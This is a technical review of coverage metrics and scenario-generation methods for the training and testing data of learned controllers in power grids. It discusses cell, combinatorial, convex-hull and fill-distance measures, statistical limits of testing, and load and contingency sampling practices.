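# Training-data coverage metrics and scenario generation for the operating regions of learned controllers

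## Operating regions, learned controllers and the meaning of coverage

A learned controller is a program that learns its behaviour from training data instead of following rules written by an engineer. Developers propose such controllers for power grids, aircraft and other physical systems, where a wrong action can damage equipment or injure people. To justify relying on one, they try to show that its training data and tests reach every condition it will meet. A coverage score measures the share of a defined space of conditions that a data set reaches. Scenario generation produces those conditions, usually by simulation.

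In power engineering, an operating point is one state of the system, such as one set of loads, generator outputs and voltages. The operating region is the whole set of conditions (loads, outages, weather, equipment states) in which the developers intend the controller to work. In aviation and automated driving, the written definition of this region is called the operational design domain. A contingency is the loss of a component such as a line or a generator. N-1 means the loss of any one component, and N-2 means the loss of any two. An N-1 secure grid can lose any one component and stay within its limits.

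Giraud, Charles and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment*, call an operating point feasible if every voltage and line flow is within its limits, stable if the grid settles again after a small disturbance, and secure if it is both. The security boundary is the surface in the operating region that separates secure points from insecure ones. Its location depends partly on physics and partly on the criteria engineers choose. In their case studies, the researchers counted a point as secure only if its least damped oscillation had a damping ratio of at least 3%, a margin they chose. (For an oscillation with growth rate σ and frequency ω, the ratio is −σ/√(σ² + ω²), and at zero the oscillation never dies away.) They also left out contingencies, whereas other studies count a state as secure only if it passes the N-1 test. Two data sets can therefore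 both be described as covering the security boundary when the boundaries are defined differently.

### A network that labels grid states

To find out whether a grid would survive a contingency, engineers simulate the grid's response by solving the system's equations in small time steps. This is too slow for checking a long list of contingencies while the grid is running, so researchers run the simulations in advance, label each simulated operating point secure or insecure, and train a classifier to reproduce the labels. According to *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model* (Arowolo, Yang and Cremer, 2026), engineers usually train a separate classifier for each contingency.

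Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, lay out a simple classifier of this kind. The input is a list of numbers, such as the loads and generator outputs. Each hidden layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds constants and sets any negative result to zero. The last layer produces two scores, y₁ for safe and y₂ for unsafe. The larger score decides the label, and a tie counts as unsafe. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

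p(safe) = e^(y₁) / (e^(y₁) + e^(y₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(y₁ − y₂)))

The probabilities depend only on the gap between the two scores, and a gap of 5 gives the higher-scoring label 99.3%. The calculation doesn't measure how close the input is to the states in the training data. Because the two probabilities must add up to 1, none is left for a third answer such as "unfamiliar". If a line that was in service in every training example is now out of service, the network still produces a label, which may be wrong even if the gap is wide. Detecting that the input is unfamiliar requires a separate check.

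In Arowolo and colleagues' formulation, the true label depends on the state of the grid before the fault, X, and on the scenario, Φ, which consists of the network layout and the fault's location and duration. A classifier trained on one contingency takes only X as input, with Φ fixed. The authors call its prediction error "unbounded" when Φ changes. For a yes-or-no label, this means that the training data give no upper limit on how often the classifier will be wrong, though it might still do well on a new fault that resembles the one it was trained on.

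There is some evidence that the damage can be large in practice. *Knowledge-data fusion framework for frequency security assessment in low-inertia power systems* (2025) reports a test on China's Yunnan provincial grid in which the researchers kept samples at 40%, 50% and 60% renewable penetration out of training. These samples were out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, and the purely data-driven model degraded "catastrophically" on them. The paper proposes a rival method that combines data with physics, so the researchers had a reason to show the purely data-driven model at its worst, but the formal argument does allow this kind of failure.

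A classifier that labels states is strictly speaking an advisory tool, not a controller, but the distinction matters little once an operator or an automatic dispatch program acts on the label.

### Three claims that share one word

"The data cover the operating region" can mean that the training examples reach every part of the region or that the tests do. People also take it to mean that the controller behaves correctly across the region. Grid operators want to know this, but neither kind of coverage implies it.

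*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined neural networks that solve the power flow equations, which give a grid's voltages and flows. Adding varied grid layouts and operating scenarios to the training set improved performance in the conditions the set included, but did not guarantee reliable results outside them. Low average error also did not ensure that the networks' answers were physically feasible.

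Even wide test data leave gaps, because a test set is a finite list of points in a continuous region. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis point out that a network with high accuracy on fresh test data can still switch to a wrong answer after a tiny change in the input. They use an optimisation program to search for any input within a distance ε of a given state that changes the label. If the program proves that none exists, the label is the same at every point in that neighbourhood, which no number of samples could establish. The proof doesn't show that the label is correct. That depends on where the true security boundary lies, and finding the boundary again requires the physical model.

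Developers commonly split one data set into training and test sets, so any condition missing from the data is missing from both, and the test score doesn't measure how the model performs under it. Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022) warn in *Closing the Loop* that people can trust a model too much because it scores excellently on such a test set, even though it may perform very poorly when the conditions of use differ from those in the test set.

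Good behaviour doesn't strictly require even coverage, either. Giraud and colleagues trained a decision tree mostly on points close to the security boundary, and it still classified points far from the boundary accurately. A count of occupied cells would have given that training set a lower score because of the empty cells in its interior. So a coverage score can be too high or too low as a guide to behaviour, and finding out how often requires experiments.

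### Where coverage scores come from

In the most common family of methods, developers sample scenarios by drawing loads, generator settings and outages, then simulate each combination and keep the results. The samples may follow historical records, spread over the whole space, or concentrate near the security boundary. The usual score is cell coverage, the share of cells in the region that contain at least one sample. This score depends heavily on how the developer divides the region, because coarser cells give a higher score for the same data. Stiasny and colleagues note that dividing ten inputs into ten intervals each already produces ten billion combinations.

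Rare-event simulation estimates a failure probability instead of a share. If a controller fails once in 10,000 realistic situations, plain random sampling needs about 10,000 runs, on average, to see one failure. Importance sampling draws cases from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights each case by how much more or less likely it is in reality than in that distribution. Grid researchers often use "importance sampling" to mean the first step alone. For example, Giraud and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped distribution to feasible points near the boundary, reduced its covariance to a quarter and sampled from the result without reweighting. This can produce a useful training set, but it doesn't give a failure probability.

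The choice of distribution also explains why grid studies seem to disagree about how common insecure states are. Arowolo and colleagues say that insecure states are rare in plain random sampling, while Giraud and colleagues say that the insecure region is much larger than the secure one. Both can be true because operators keep grids away from insecure states, so realistic samples are mostly secure, whereas most samples spread evenly over every possible setting break some limit. A coverage figure is therefore of little use unless the developer also reports which of these spaces the samples came from.

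Neural coverage criteria compute a score from a network's activations, on the theory that a good test set should exercise most of what the network can do. The best known is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) reached 100% neuron coverage on a small digit-reading network with two inputs. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that tests built mainly on accuracy, input diversity or neural coverage give limited evidence about the safety of a whole system, though this is a judgement from a research seminar rather than a measurement.

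### The older argument in software testing

Neural coverage criteria borrow from ordinary software testing. Statement coverage is the share of a program's executable statements that its tests run, and branch coverage, or decision coverage, is the share of its branches that they take. Modified condition/decision coverage is stricter. It requires tests in which each condition independently affects a decision, and the aviation standard DO-178B requires it for the most critical airborne software. Coverage is useful because a test cannot find a bug in code that it never runs, although a test that runs the code may still miss the bug. These measures do not carry over directly to a neural network, because its code runs much the same arithmetic for every input and does not show how the network reaches a decision.

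Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined whether test suites with higher coverage detect faults better. They drew 31,000 random subsets of the developers' tests for five large Java programs, at fixed sizes of 3, 10, 30, 100 and so on. They used mutants as the faults. These are copies of the program with one small change, such as a negated condition. A set of tests "kills" a mutant if at least one test fails on it.

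When the size of the test sets was ignored, coverage and the share of all mutants killed rose together, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95. But bigger test sets run more code and also kill more mutants, so the researchers compared sets of equal size. The correlations then fell to low or moderate. They dropped from at least 0.80 to roughly zero for the date library Joda Time, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents. Stricter kinds of coverage added little.

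The paper's title overstates its results. The low correlations came mostly from a normalised measure, which counts only mutants in code that the tests ran. This measure largely removes the effect of how much code the tests run, which is what coverage measures. The correlation between coverage and the plain share of mutants killed generally stayed moderate, even when test suite size was held fixed.

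At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues reported nearly the opposite in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014). They compared some 250 Java projects, using each project's existing tests, and found that statement coverage predicted mutant kills best. Adding the number of tests to the model did not improve it. This result is open to an objection Inozemtseva and Holmes had already raised, that regression has difficulty separating the effects of two correlated predictors.

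Six years later Gopinath and Holmes were both among the eight authors of Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, which argues that fixing the size was a mistake. Nobody sets out to write exactly 100 tests. Programmers add tests to exercise more behaviour, and the count grows as a result, so holding it constant removes part of the effect under study. There is a statistical trap as well. If an outcome is yes or no (the tests caught this bug or they didn't) and happens with probability p, its correlation with a normally distributed score cannot exceed

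r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p)),

where z is the 1 − p quantile of the standard normal distribution. The ceiling is about 0.8 at p = 0.5 and 0.58 at p = 0.1 or 0.9. For one real bug, 23 of the 6,068 available tests exposed it, and a random tenth of the tests caught it 91% of the time. Even a perfect relationship would then have shown up as 0.56, which a reader would call moderate.

This ceiling most affects studies of single real bugs. Inozemtseva and Holmes correlated ranks, and their outcome was the share of many mutants detected, so the formula doesn't invalidate their results. The new experiment is the more persuasive part of the reply. On 231 real faults, tests that Chen and colleagues chose to raise coverage caught more faults than the same number of tests chosen at random. However, when they shrank a fault-detecting set of tests while keeping its coverage complete, it often stopped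 detecting the fault. Coverage was therefore a decent guide to which test to add next, but complete coverage was poor evidence that the tests were sufficient.

Results for AI-written tests are similarly mixed. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examines about 101,000 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models worked from the corrected code, those whose tests had higher branch coverage also caught more real bugs (r = 0.86, though from only 13 data points), and fixing the number of tests at 5 or 10 barely changed the correlation. Among sets of tests from a single model, the correlation was typically below 0.2. When the models worked from the buggy code, it was weak on every comparison, partly because they often treated the faulty behaviour as intended and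 wrote tests that required it. A learned controller may also be faulty when its developer tests it, but a grid simulator provides an independent answer that the language models lacked.

A coverage score can also saturate. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found that line coverage was near 100% while the share of mutants killed varied widely, and the correlation between the two was 0.11.

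Nearly all of this research counts the faults that tests caught. There is less evidence about the faults that remain, which are the ones that affect users. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) reports that Kochhar and colleagues compared coverage with bugs reported after release in 100 open-source Java projects and found no significant correlation at the project level. Projects differ in many other ways, such as how many people use them and report bugs, so this result doesn't show that coverage is useless. But tests can expose many failures in one part of a system and leave the rest as it was, and nobody knows the total number of failures, so the number found doesn't show how many remain. The question for a learned controller is therefore whether a higher coverage score means more failures found or fewer left.

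## Mathematical limits on what a finite sample can cover

For most coverage scores, one can calculate how many samples are needed before a high value means much. The number ranges from a few hundred to far more than any computer could simulate.

### Cells

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, divide each parameter's range into bins, so that a cell is one combination of bins. Before computing cell coverage, they strike out the cells that are provably impossible or harmless:

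coverage = (remaining cells with at least one sample) / (all remaining cells).

Ten parameters with ten bins each produce 10¹⁰ cells. A million simulations would cover only 0.01% of them, even if each landed in a different cell. Stefani and colleagues excluded about 60% of the cells in their case study of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but the same reduction here would still leave four billion.

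Random sampling also wastes draws on cells that already hold a sample. If k of M equally likely cells are still empty, the next draw hits an empty one with probability k/M, so filling one more takes M/k draws on average. Adding these up gives

M(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M) ≈ M(ln M + 0.577),

or about 98,000 draws for 10,000 cells. The first 9,900 cells take about 46,000 draws and the last hundred take the other 52,000. If some cells are rarer than others, the total is higher still.

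Even a perfect coverage score leaves most of each cell untested. A cell counts as covered once it contains one sample, but if unsafe states take up 1% of the cell, a randomly placed sample misses them 99% of the time. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulations of a surgical robot, reaching every cell did not reveal all the behaviour inside the cells.

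A failure region can also fill a tiny share of the parameter space even if it spans a sizable part of each parameter's range. Suppose a controller fails whenever each of ten parameters lies in a particular fifth of its range. The region's share of the space is 0.2¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁷, so uniform random sampling needs about ten million draws, on average, to hit it once. If the failure depends on only two of the parameters, the share is 4% and the average is 25 draws.

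### Combinations of a few parameters

Combinatorial testing relies on most failures being of the two-parameter kind. Its score is t-way combinatorial coverage, which Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define as

CCₜ = (t-way value combinations in the data) / (all valid t-way value combinations).

A 2-way combination is a pair such as "load A in bin 3, load B in bin 7". Ten parameters with ten bins each have 45 pairs of parameters and 100 combinations per pair, so there are only 4,500 combinations to cover, and each test covers 45 of them. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Advanced Combinatorial Test Methods for System Reliability*, give the example of a factory system with 20 controls and ten settings each, which has 10²⁰ possible configurations. Fewer than 200 well-chosen tests are enough to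 cover every pair of settings.

The coverage score depends on whether one counts fully covered pairs of variables or the individual settings of each pair. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* scores four tests of four on/off variables at 33%, because only two of the six pairs of variables appear in all four possible settings. Cody and colleagues' formula counts each setting separately and would score the same tests at 67% or higher.

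Studies of real bugs support testing small combinations of factors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reports on its website *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* that all or nearly all the software failures its researchers examined involved between one and six factors. One medical ventilator could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres a minute, so any test with both conditions could have exposed the fault. In a web server that Kuhn and colleagues describe, about 40% of failures needed only one value to trigger them, and almost 90% needed three or fewer.

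Those programs were written by hand, and a bug in such a program often appears only when a few explicit conditions are met. A neural network mixes all its inputs in every calculation, and some of a grid's limits depend on the sum of many loads, so the same pattern may not hold. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that one test can expose a conventional bug, whereas a model may need many examples of a combination before it learns anything from it. Ordinary combinatorial coverage counts a combination as covered whether it appears once or a thousand times. In their pilot experiments, uneven frequencies sometimes hurt performance and sometimes improved it, and adding data did not always undo the effect.

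Cody and colleagues report more encouraging results for a network trained on upright handwritten digits and tested on rotated ones. They described each image by four coarse features and separated out the test images containing a pair of feature values that never occurred together in training. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the network classified 18% of these images correctly, against 49% of the others. They present this as a rebuttal to critics who had found no link between coverage and errors on natural inputs.

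However, the rebuttal depends on the choice of features. One of the four came from a separate network that compresses images, and without it the researchers found no correlation between coverage and error. The share of new combinations also did not reliably show how far accuracy had fallen. It was 7% both at 15 degrees, where accuracy was 95%, and at 75 degrees, where accuracy was 20%. By contrast, the share of training combinations missing from the test images rose steadily as accuracy fell. Combinatorial coverage was therefore useful for identifying harder images within a test set, but a low share of new combinations did not mean the network was safe to use.

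### Why the total load barely moves

Grid researchers commonly draw each load independently and uniformly from a range around its normal value. *A Principled Framework to Evaluate Quality of AC-OPF Datasets for Machine Learning* (Baù, Perbellini and Grillo, 2025) lists 15 studies of machine learning for AC optimal power flow, the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that keep a grid within its limits. Eight of the studies used a range of ±20%, five ±10% and two ±70%.

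This spreads every load over its whole range but hardly changes the total. A load drawn evenly from ±20% has a standard deviation of 20%/√3, or 11.5% of its normal value. The variances of independent loads add, so the standard deviation of the sum grows with √n while the sum itself grows with n. For n equal loads,

standard deviation of total load = 11.5% / √n.

If 100 equal loads are each drawn independently and uniformly within ±20% of normal, their total has a standard deviation of about 1.2%. About 95% of samples have a total within 2.3% of normal. A total 5% above normal occurs about once in 150,000 draws, and a billion billion draws would probably contain none that is 10% above. Widening the range to ±70% raises the standard deviation only to 4%. Totals cluster less tightly around normal if a few large loads dominate the sum, and more tightly in a grid with thousands of loads.

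Real loads are correlated because events such as a cold evening raise most of them together. If every pair of the 100 loads had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the total would be 8.2%, seven times its value for independent loads. The independently drawn data therefore leave out heavily and lightly loaded states that operators encounter. Baù and colleagues note that total load strongly influences the cheapest dispatch.

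Combinatorial coverage does not detect this gap. One hundred loads with ten bins each have 495,000 pairwise combinations, and 1,000 random draws cover all but about 20 of them, for a score above 99.99%. Yet there is about a 99% chance that the total load stays within 5% of normal in all 1,000 samples.

Some researchers instead sample evenly from a polytope, a region with flat faces, defined by limits on each load and on combinations of loads. Baù and colleagues explain that this has the same problem. The number of samples with a given total load is proportional to the volume of the slice of the polytope at that total. Near the highest possible total, nearly every load must be close to its own maximum, so the slice is tiny. With 100 loads, a slice has 99 dimensions, and shrinking it by 10% in every direction leaves 0.9⁹⁹, or 0.003%, of its volume. Almost all the samples therefore come from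 the widest slices, in the middle. The remedy is to choose the total first and then the individual loads.

### Hulls, gaps and densities

Cells and combinations depend on how the developer draws the bins. Geometric measures avoid bins altogether.

The convex hull of a data set is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every sample. In two dimensions, it is the shape a rubber band makes around the points. A new point x lies inside it if x is a weighted average of samples, x = Σwᵢxᵢ, with no negative weights and weights that sum to 1. Developers can use the hull's volume as a coverage score, or raise an alarm when a new input falls outside the hull. As Stefani and colleagues note, the hull does not reflect how densely the samples fill it. In an extreme case, a data set with one sample at each of the 1,024 corners of a ten-dimensional box scores 100%, because its hull is the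 whole box. If each side of the box is divided into ten intervals, those samples occupy only 1,024 of the ten billion cells.

The opposite problem appears when there are many parameters. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that above about 100 dimensions a new point almost never lies inside the convex hull of any realistic training set. In one experiment, they used only some of the dimensions of a trained network's internal description of images from ImageNet, a large photo collection. The share of test images that fell inside the hull of a million training images was 90% with 10 dimensions, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30.

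*Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) summarises how many random points are needed before their convex hull fills most of a region. For a d-dimensional cube, the number grows roughly as 2.14ᵈ, which is about 10³³ for 100 parameters. For a ball, it grows faster, as d^(d/2). Balestriero and colleagues quote a much lower threshold for the ball, about 2^(d/2)/d, which contradicts the result Frieze and colleagues cite. The higher figure strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' argument.

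Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside the hull is a poor guide to performance, since networks read images well even though nearly all new images lie outside it. Their critics mostly accept the geometry, but they use different coordinates and object to the conclusion that networks always extrapolate. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) argues that images vary along far fewer directions than they have pixels, and that a new image may lie among the training images when measured along those directions. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) considers both accounts probably right, and adds that networks are likely to do badly on inputs outside the smaller set of images that those directions describe. Balestriero and colleagues had already tested part of the objection, and found that even when their data lay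 along a single curve, new points fell outside the hull if the curve bent through many dimensions.

For power grids, how much the convex hull of the samples covers depends heavily on where the samples came from. Weather and time of day drive most loads together, so historical records probably vary in a few main directions, whereas 100 independently drawn loads vary in 100 directions. With independently drawn loads, an alarm for inputs outside the hull would go off for nearly every new state. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) raises the same concern about restricting an optimiser to the hull when it uses a learned model, and describes adding a margin to the hull as an alternative.

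Fill distance measures gaps directly. It is the distance from the worst-served point in the region to its nearest sample:

h = max over x of ( min over i of ‖x − xᵢ‖ ).

The fill distance h is the largest distance from any point in the operating region to its nearest sample. Unlike the convex hull, it detects holes inside the data. However, it depends on how the developer scales volts against megawatts, and a single remote, irrelevant gap can determine its value. A small h also requires many samples. If ten inputs each range from 0 to 1 and h must be 0.1, balls of radius 0.1 around the samples must cover the whole input box, which has a volume of 1. Each ball has a volume of 2.55 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the data set needs at least 3.9 billion samples. Halving h multiplies this minimum by 1,024.

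A density estimate describes how thickly the samples lie around a point. The common kernel method puts a small bump K of width b on each of the N samples and adds them up:

density(x) = (1 / (N·bᵈ)) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/b).

Stefani and colleagues report that Hirschle and colleagues prefer this method for finding thinly sampled regions, partly because the hull is slow to compute with many parameters. They also compared it with drawing a sphere around every sample, which can give coverage above 100%. But the density depends on b, and a value that is too small makes most of the region appear empty, while one that is too large hides real gaps. A low density shows only that the developer seldom sampled there, so the controller may still work well in that region, and it may fail where the samples are dense.

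### When coverage does imply correctness

Coverage can prove that a controller is safe if the developer knows how quickly the outcome can change between samples. Let m(x) be the safety margin at state x, such as the gap between a line's flow and its limit, and suppose it satisfies

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every pair of states.

L is called a Lipschitz constant. If the margin is at least γ at every sample, and every state lies within h of a sample, then the margin anywhere is at least γ − Lh. The controller is therefore safe throughout the region whenever

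L × h < γ.

*Learning Input-Constrained Funnel Controllers from State Trajectory Data* (2026) contains a certificate of this form that adds together gaps in time and in state. *On minimizing the training set fill distance in machine learning regression* (2023) uses a similar argument for prediction errors. It derives an upper bound on a model's largest expected error that increases linearly with the fill distance and also includes the error on the training data.

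The difficulty is the number of samples required. If L is 5 and the smallest margin among the samples is 0.5, h must be below 0.1, which for ten inputs requires the 3.9 billion samples calculated above. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) gives a corresponding upper limit of (2D/ε)ᵈ on the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover a d-dimensional region of size D. Both limits grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

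Developers can save samples by spacing them unevenly. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, use a barrier function B, which is negative inside the region they want to certify and zero at its edge. If B never rises above zero, the system never leaves. They divide the region into layers by the value of B. To show that the system stays inside, the samples in a layer whose outer edge has B = γ need a spacing of at most

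(δ + (1 − α)|γ|) / (L_B × L_f),

where L_B and L_f limit how fast B and the controlled system change, and α and δ set how strict a test each sample must pass. At the region's edge γ is zero and the samples must be close together. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, samples in a layer where γ is −0.1 can be ten times as far apart. This fits the decision tree of Giraud and colleagues, which did well with few samples away from the security boundary.

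*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) shows how such a certificate can go wrong. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues trained a controller in simulation to keep eight houses between 20°C and 26°C. They then multiplied the gaps in their data by estimated Lipschitz constants, which gave 0.372°C for temperature, 0.277°C for weather and occupancy, 0.332°C for control actions and 0.016°C for disturbances. These add up to a buffer of 0.997°C. Half the comfort band is 3.0°C, so they certified the controller with 2.003°C to spare.

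The theorem behind this is sound, but the numbers don't satisfy its conditions. It requires a sample close to every state in the safe region. The researchers instead measured the largest distance from any sample to its nearest neighbour, which stays small when the samples form tight clusters with empty space between them. Their figure for the temperatures was 0.0107°C. Covering all combinations of eight temperatures between 20°C and 26°C that finely would take more than 10¹⁹ samples, while a simulated year has 52,560 time steps. They also estimated the building's Lipschitz constants from the steepest changes in their data, and the true maximum could be higher. Finally, the theorem requires the sampled temperatures to stay at least 0.997°C inside the comfort band, but the researchers report only that they stayed within the band. (The certified controller is also a retrained version. The one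 in the paper's main comparison left the comfort band in 15.4% of time steps.)

Some systems have no finite L. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies simulated machines that change behaviour abruptly, such as a cart that stops instantly when it hits a wall. If two smooth models differ by a given amount at one point, they must also differ over a surrounding region of some minimum size, so tests have some chance of sampling that region. With an abrupt change, the region can be arbitrarily small. Grids contain many abrupt changes, because protective relays disconnect lines and generators when a measurement crosses a threshold. Losing a line also changes the network abruptly, so a certificate for the intact grid doesn't cover the grid without that line.

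### What a run of passes proves

Developers who cannot obtain a proof can still estimate how often the controller fails. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of the situations in some distribution. The chance that N independent tests from that distribution all pass is (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.1%, this chance first falls below 1% at N = 4,603, and it is smaller for any higher p. A developer who runs 4,603 tests without a failure can therefore state with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

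The number of parameters doesn't appear in the calculation, so the rule works as well for 1,000 inputs as for two, but its conclusion is much weaker than that of the Lipschitz argument. A controller that acts every ten minutes makes 52,560 decisions a year, so a failure rate of 0.1% per decision would allow about 50 failures a year. A set of 4,603 evenly spread tests would miss the ten-parameter failure region described earlier, whose share is 10⁻⁷, 99.95% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ takes 46 million tests without a failure, so engineers use rare-event simulation for very small probabilities.

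The tests must also be independent, which rules out using 4,603 consecutive moments from one simulated day. Developers cannot keep adjusting the controller until it passes the same tests, because those tests then no longer count as fresh draws.

Above all, the conclusion applies only to the distribution that supplied the tests. Aguilar Martín tested a model of a cart by comparing it with the real simulation while the cart moved at random. With the wall at its farthest position, only 0.24% of these runs touched it, so a set of 1,000 runs would have about a 9% chance of missing it entirely, and a model without the wall would then pass. But a planner that relied on this model drove towards a large reward beyond the wall and got stuck in every episode. A controller's actions affect which states it reaches, so it may steer into states that were rare in testing.

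A different estimate uses the pattern of cells that the samples reached. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised it during their wartime codebreaking. It gives the chance that the next sample will land in a cell no earlier sample has reached:

unseen probability ≈ f₁ / N,

where f₁ is the number of cells that hold exactly one of the N samples. A cell with probability p holds exactly one sample with probability Np(1 − p)^(N−1). Dividing by N and adding over all cells gives Σp(1 − p)^(N−1), which is the average probability of the cells still empty after N − 1 draws.

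If 10,000 simulated scenarios leave 120 cells with a single sample each, the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next scenario falls in an unvisited cell is 120/10,000, or 1.2%. The same data could cover less than 0.001% of all cells if the unvisited cells almost never occur. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful to an operator than cell coverage, as long as the scenarios follow realistic frequencies.

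Marcel Böhme brought the method into software testing with *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018), which treats each distinct behaviour of a program as a species and each random test as a sighting. If no test has yet exposed a bug, the first bug found will be a new species, so the chance of finding a new species is an upper limit on the chance of finding a bug. The estimate assumes a fixed sampling distribution. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz showed that the estimate becomes biased when a testing tool changes its sampling in response to what it has found. Grid methods that steer their samples towards the security boundary have the same problem.

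When cells are treated as the species, the upper limit does not hold for a learned controller, because the controller can also fail in an untested part of a cell that already holds many samples. The estimate can be too low as well. The estimate is zero if every occupied cell holds at least two samples, even though 10,000 draws would almost certainly miss a region with a probability of 10⁻⁷.

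## Comparisons of methods for sampling grid loads and contingencies

Most data sets for learned grid controllers come from simulation. According to *PGLearn* (2025), privacy and security rules prevent transmission operators from publishing their data, so researchers usually generate loads and outages for a public test grid. The sampling method largely determines which of the grid's limits appear in the data.

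### From a test grid to a data set

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a range for each load, most often ±20% of its normal value.
2. Draw the loads. Each has an active part, which does useful work, and a reactive part, which mainly affects voltage.
3. Remove components to represent contingencies. Some studies skip this step.
4. Solve the grid's equations. An AC power flow takes the generator settings as given, so the resulting state may break limits. An AC optimal power flow chooses the settings itself and returns only states within limits.
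5. Discard, repair or keep the cases that have no acceptable solution.

The order in which a program removes components and optimizes generator settings affects whether its cases can include overloads. *GENCO* (Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, gridfm-datakit, that offers both orders. In its power-flow mode, the program finds the cheapest generator settings for the intact grid, removes components, and solves the power flow without changing the settings. A line may end up overloaded, as it might just after a real outage. In its optimal-power-flow mode, the program removes the components first and then finds the cheapest settings, so every case it keeps is within limits. Such cases cannot be used to test how a controller handles an overload. The same is true of *OPFData* (Lovett, Zgubič and colleagues, 2024), a widely used collection of optimal-power-flow solutions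 for grids with up to 13,659 buses (the points where lines, loads and generators connect).

### How outage lists grow

A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single outages (N-1), 499,500 pairs (N-2) and about 166 million triples (N-3). Each case also needs testing under many load patterns, because a line that is unimportant at night may be critical during the evening peak. Checking every pair under 10,000 load patterns would take about five billion simulations. If a developer draws one random pair for each load pattern, the data cover at most about 2% of the pairs, each usually under only one pattern.

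Lovett and colleagues included single outages. Puech and colleagues' program can remove any number of components, either by listing all combinations or by drawing them at random and rejecting those that split the grid into islands. Rejecting them keeps the equations solvable but leaves out some of the most disruptive outages.

Other researchers shorten the list of contingencies. *Efficient Database Generation for Data-driven Security Assessment of Power Systems* (Thams, Venzke and colleagues, 2018) uses network theory to pick out the most critical ones. However, *A Diffusion-based Generative Machine Learning Paradigm for Dynamic Contingency Screening* (Tran, Muknahallipatna and colleagues, 2025) points out that an outage's severity depends on the operating point. A fixed shortlist can therefore miss an outage that is dangerous only under unusual loads.

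### Uniform and Latin hypercube draws

Checking every combination of settings is possible only on tiny grids. Thams and colleagues calculated that varying generator output on a 14-bus grid in 1 MW steps gives about 2.5 million operating points for a single load pattern. For a 162-bus grid, the figure is 7 × 10²⁹.

The most common alternative is to draw each load independently and uniformly from its range. Latin hypercube sampling is a variant that covers each load's range evenly. To produce 100 samples, a developer cuts each range into 100 slices and uses each slice exactly once. The slices of different loads are combined at random, so the total load still clusters about as tightly as it does under independent sampling. Thams and colleagues used Latin hypercube sampling and also spaced the samples as far apart as possible.

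### Cutting away impossible states

When the sampling ranges are wide, most random draws produce states that would violate the grid's limits. *Efficient Creation of Datasets for Data-Driven Power System Applications* (Venzke, Molzahn and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) presents a method that rules out large regions of such states without simulating each one.

They first replace the grid's equations with looser ones, called a convex relaxation. The solutions of the looser equations form a region without dents or holes, and this region contains every true solution. If a point x̂ fails even the looser equations, it is certainly infeasible. The researchers then find x*, the nearest point to x̂ that does satisfy them, and draw a flat boundary through x* at right angles to the line joining the two. Every point x on the same side as x̂, meaning every x with

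(x̂ − x*) · (x − x*) > 0,

is also infeasible. If a feasible point lay on that side, the straight line from x* to it would stay inside the relaxed region and pass closer to x̂ than x* does, which contradicts the choice of x*. The cut is called an infeasibility certificate.

Earlier methods, including that of Thams and colleagues, ruled out only a ball around each infeasible point and handled up to 11 control variables. Venzke and colleagues instead used hyperplanes to cut away infeasible regions, and handled 125 variables on grids of up to 500 buses. The cuts shrank the search space to between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴⁰ of its original volume.

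The cuts leave a polytope, which developers sample using a method called hit-and-run. The program starts from a point inside, picks a random direction, moves a random distance along it without leaving the polytope, and repeats. After enough moves, the points spread evenly over the polytope's volume.

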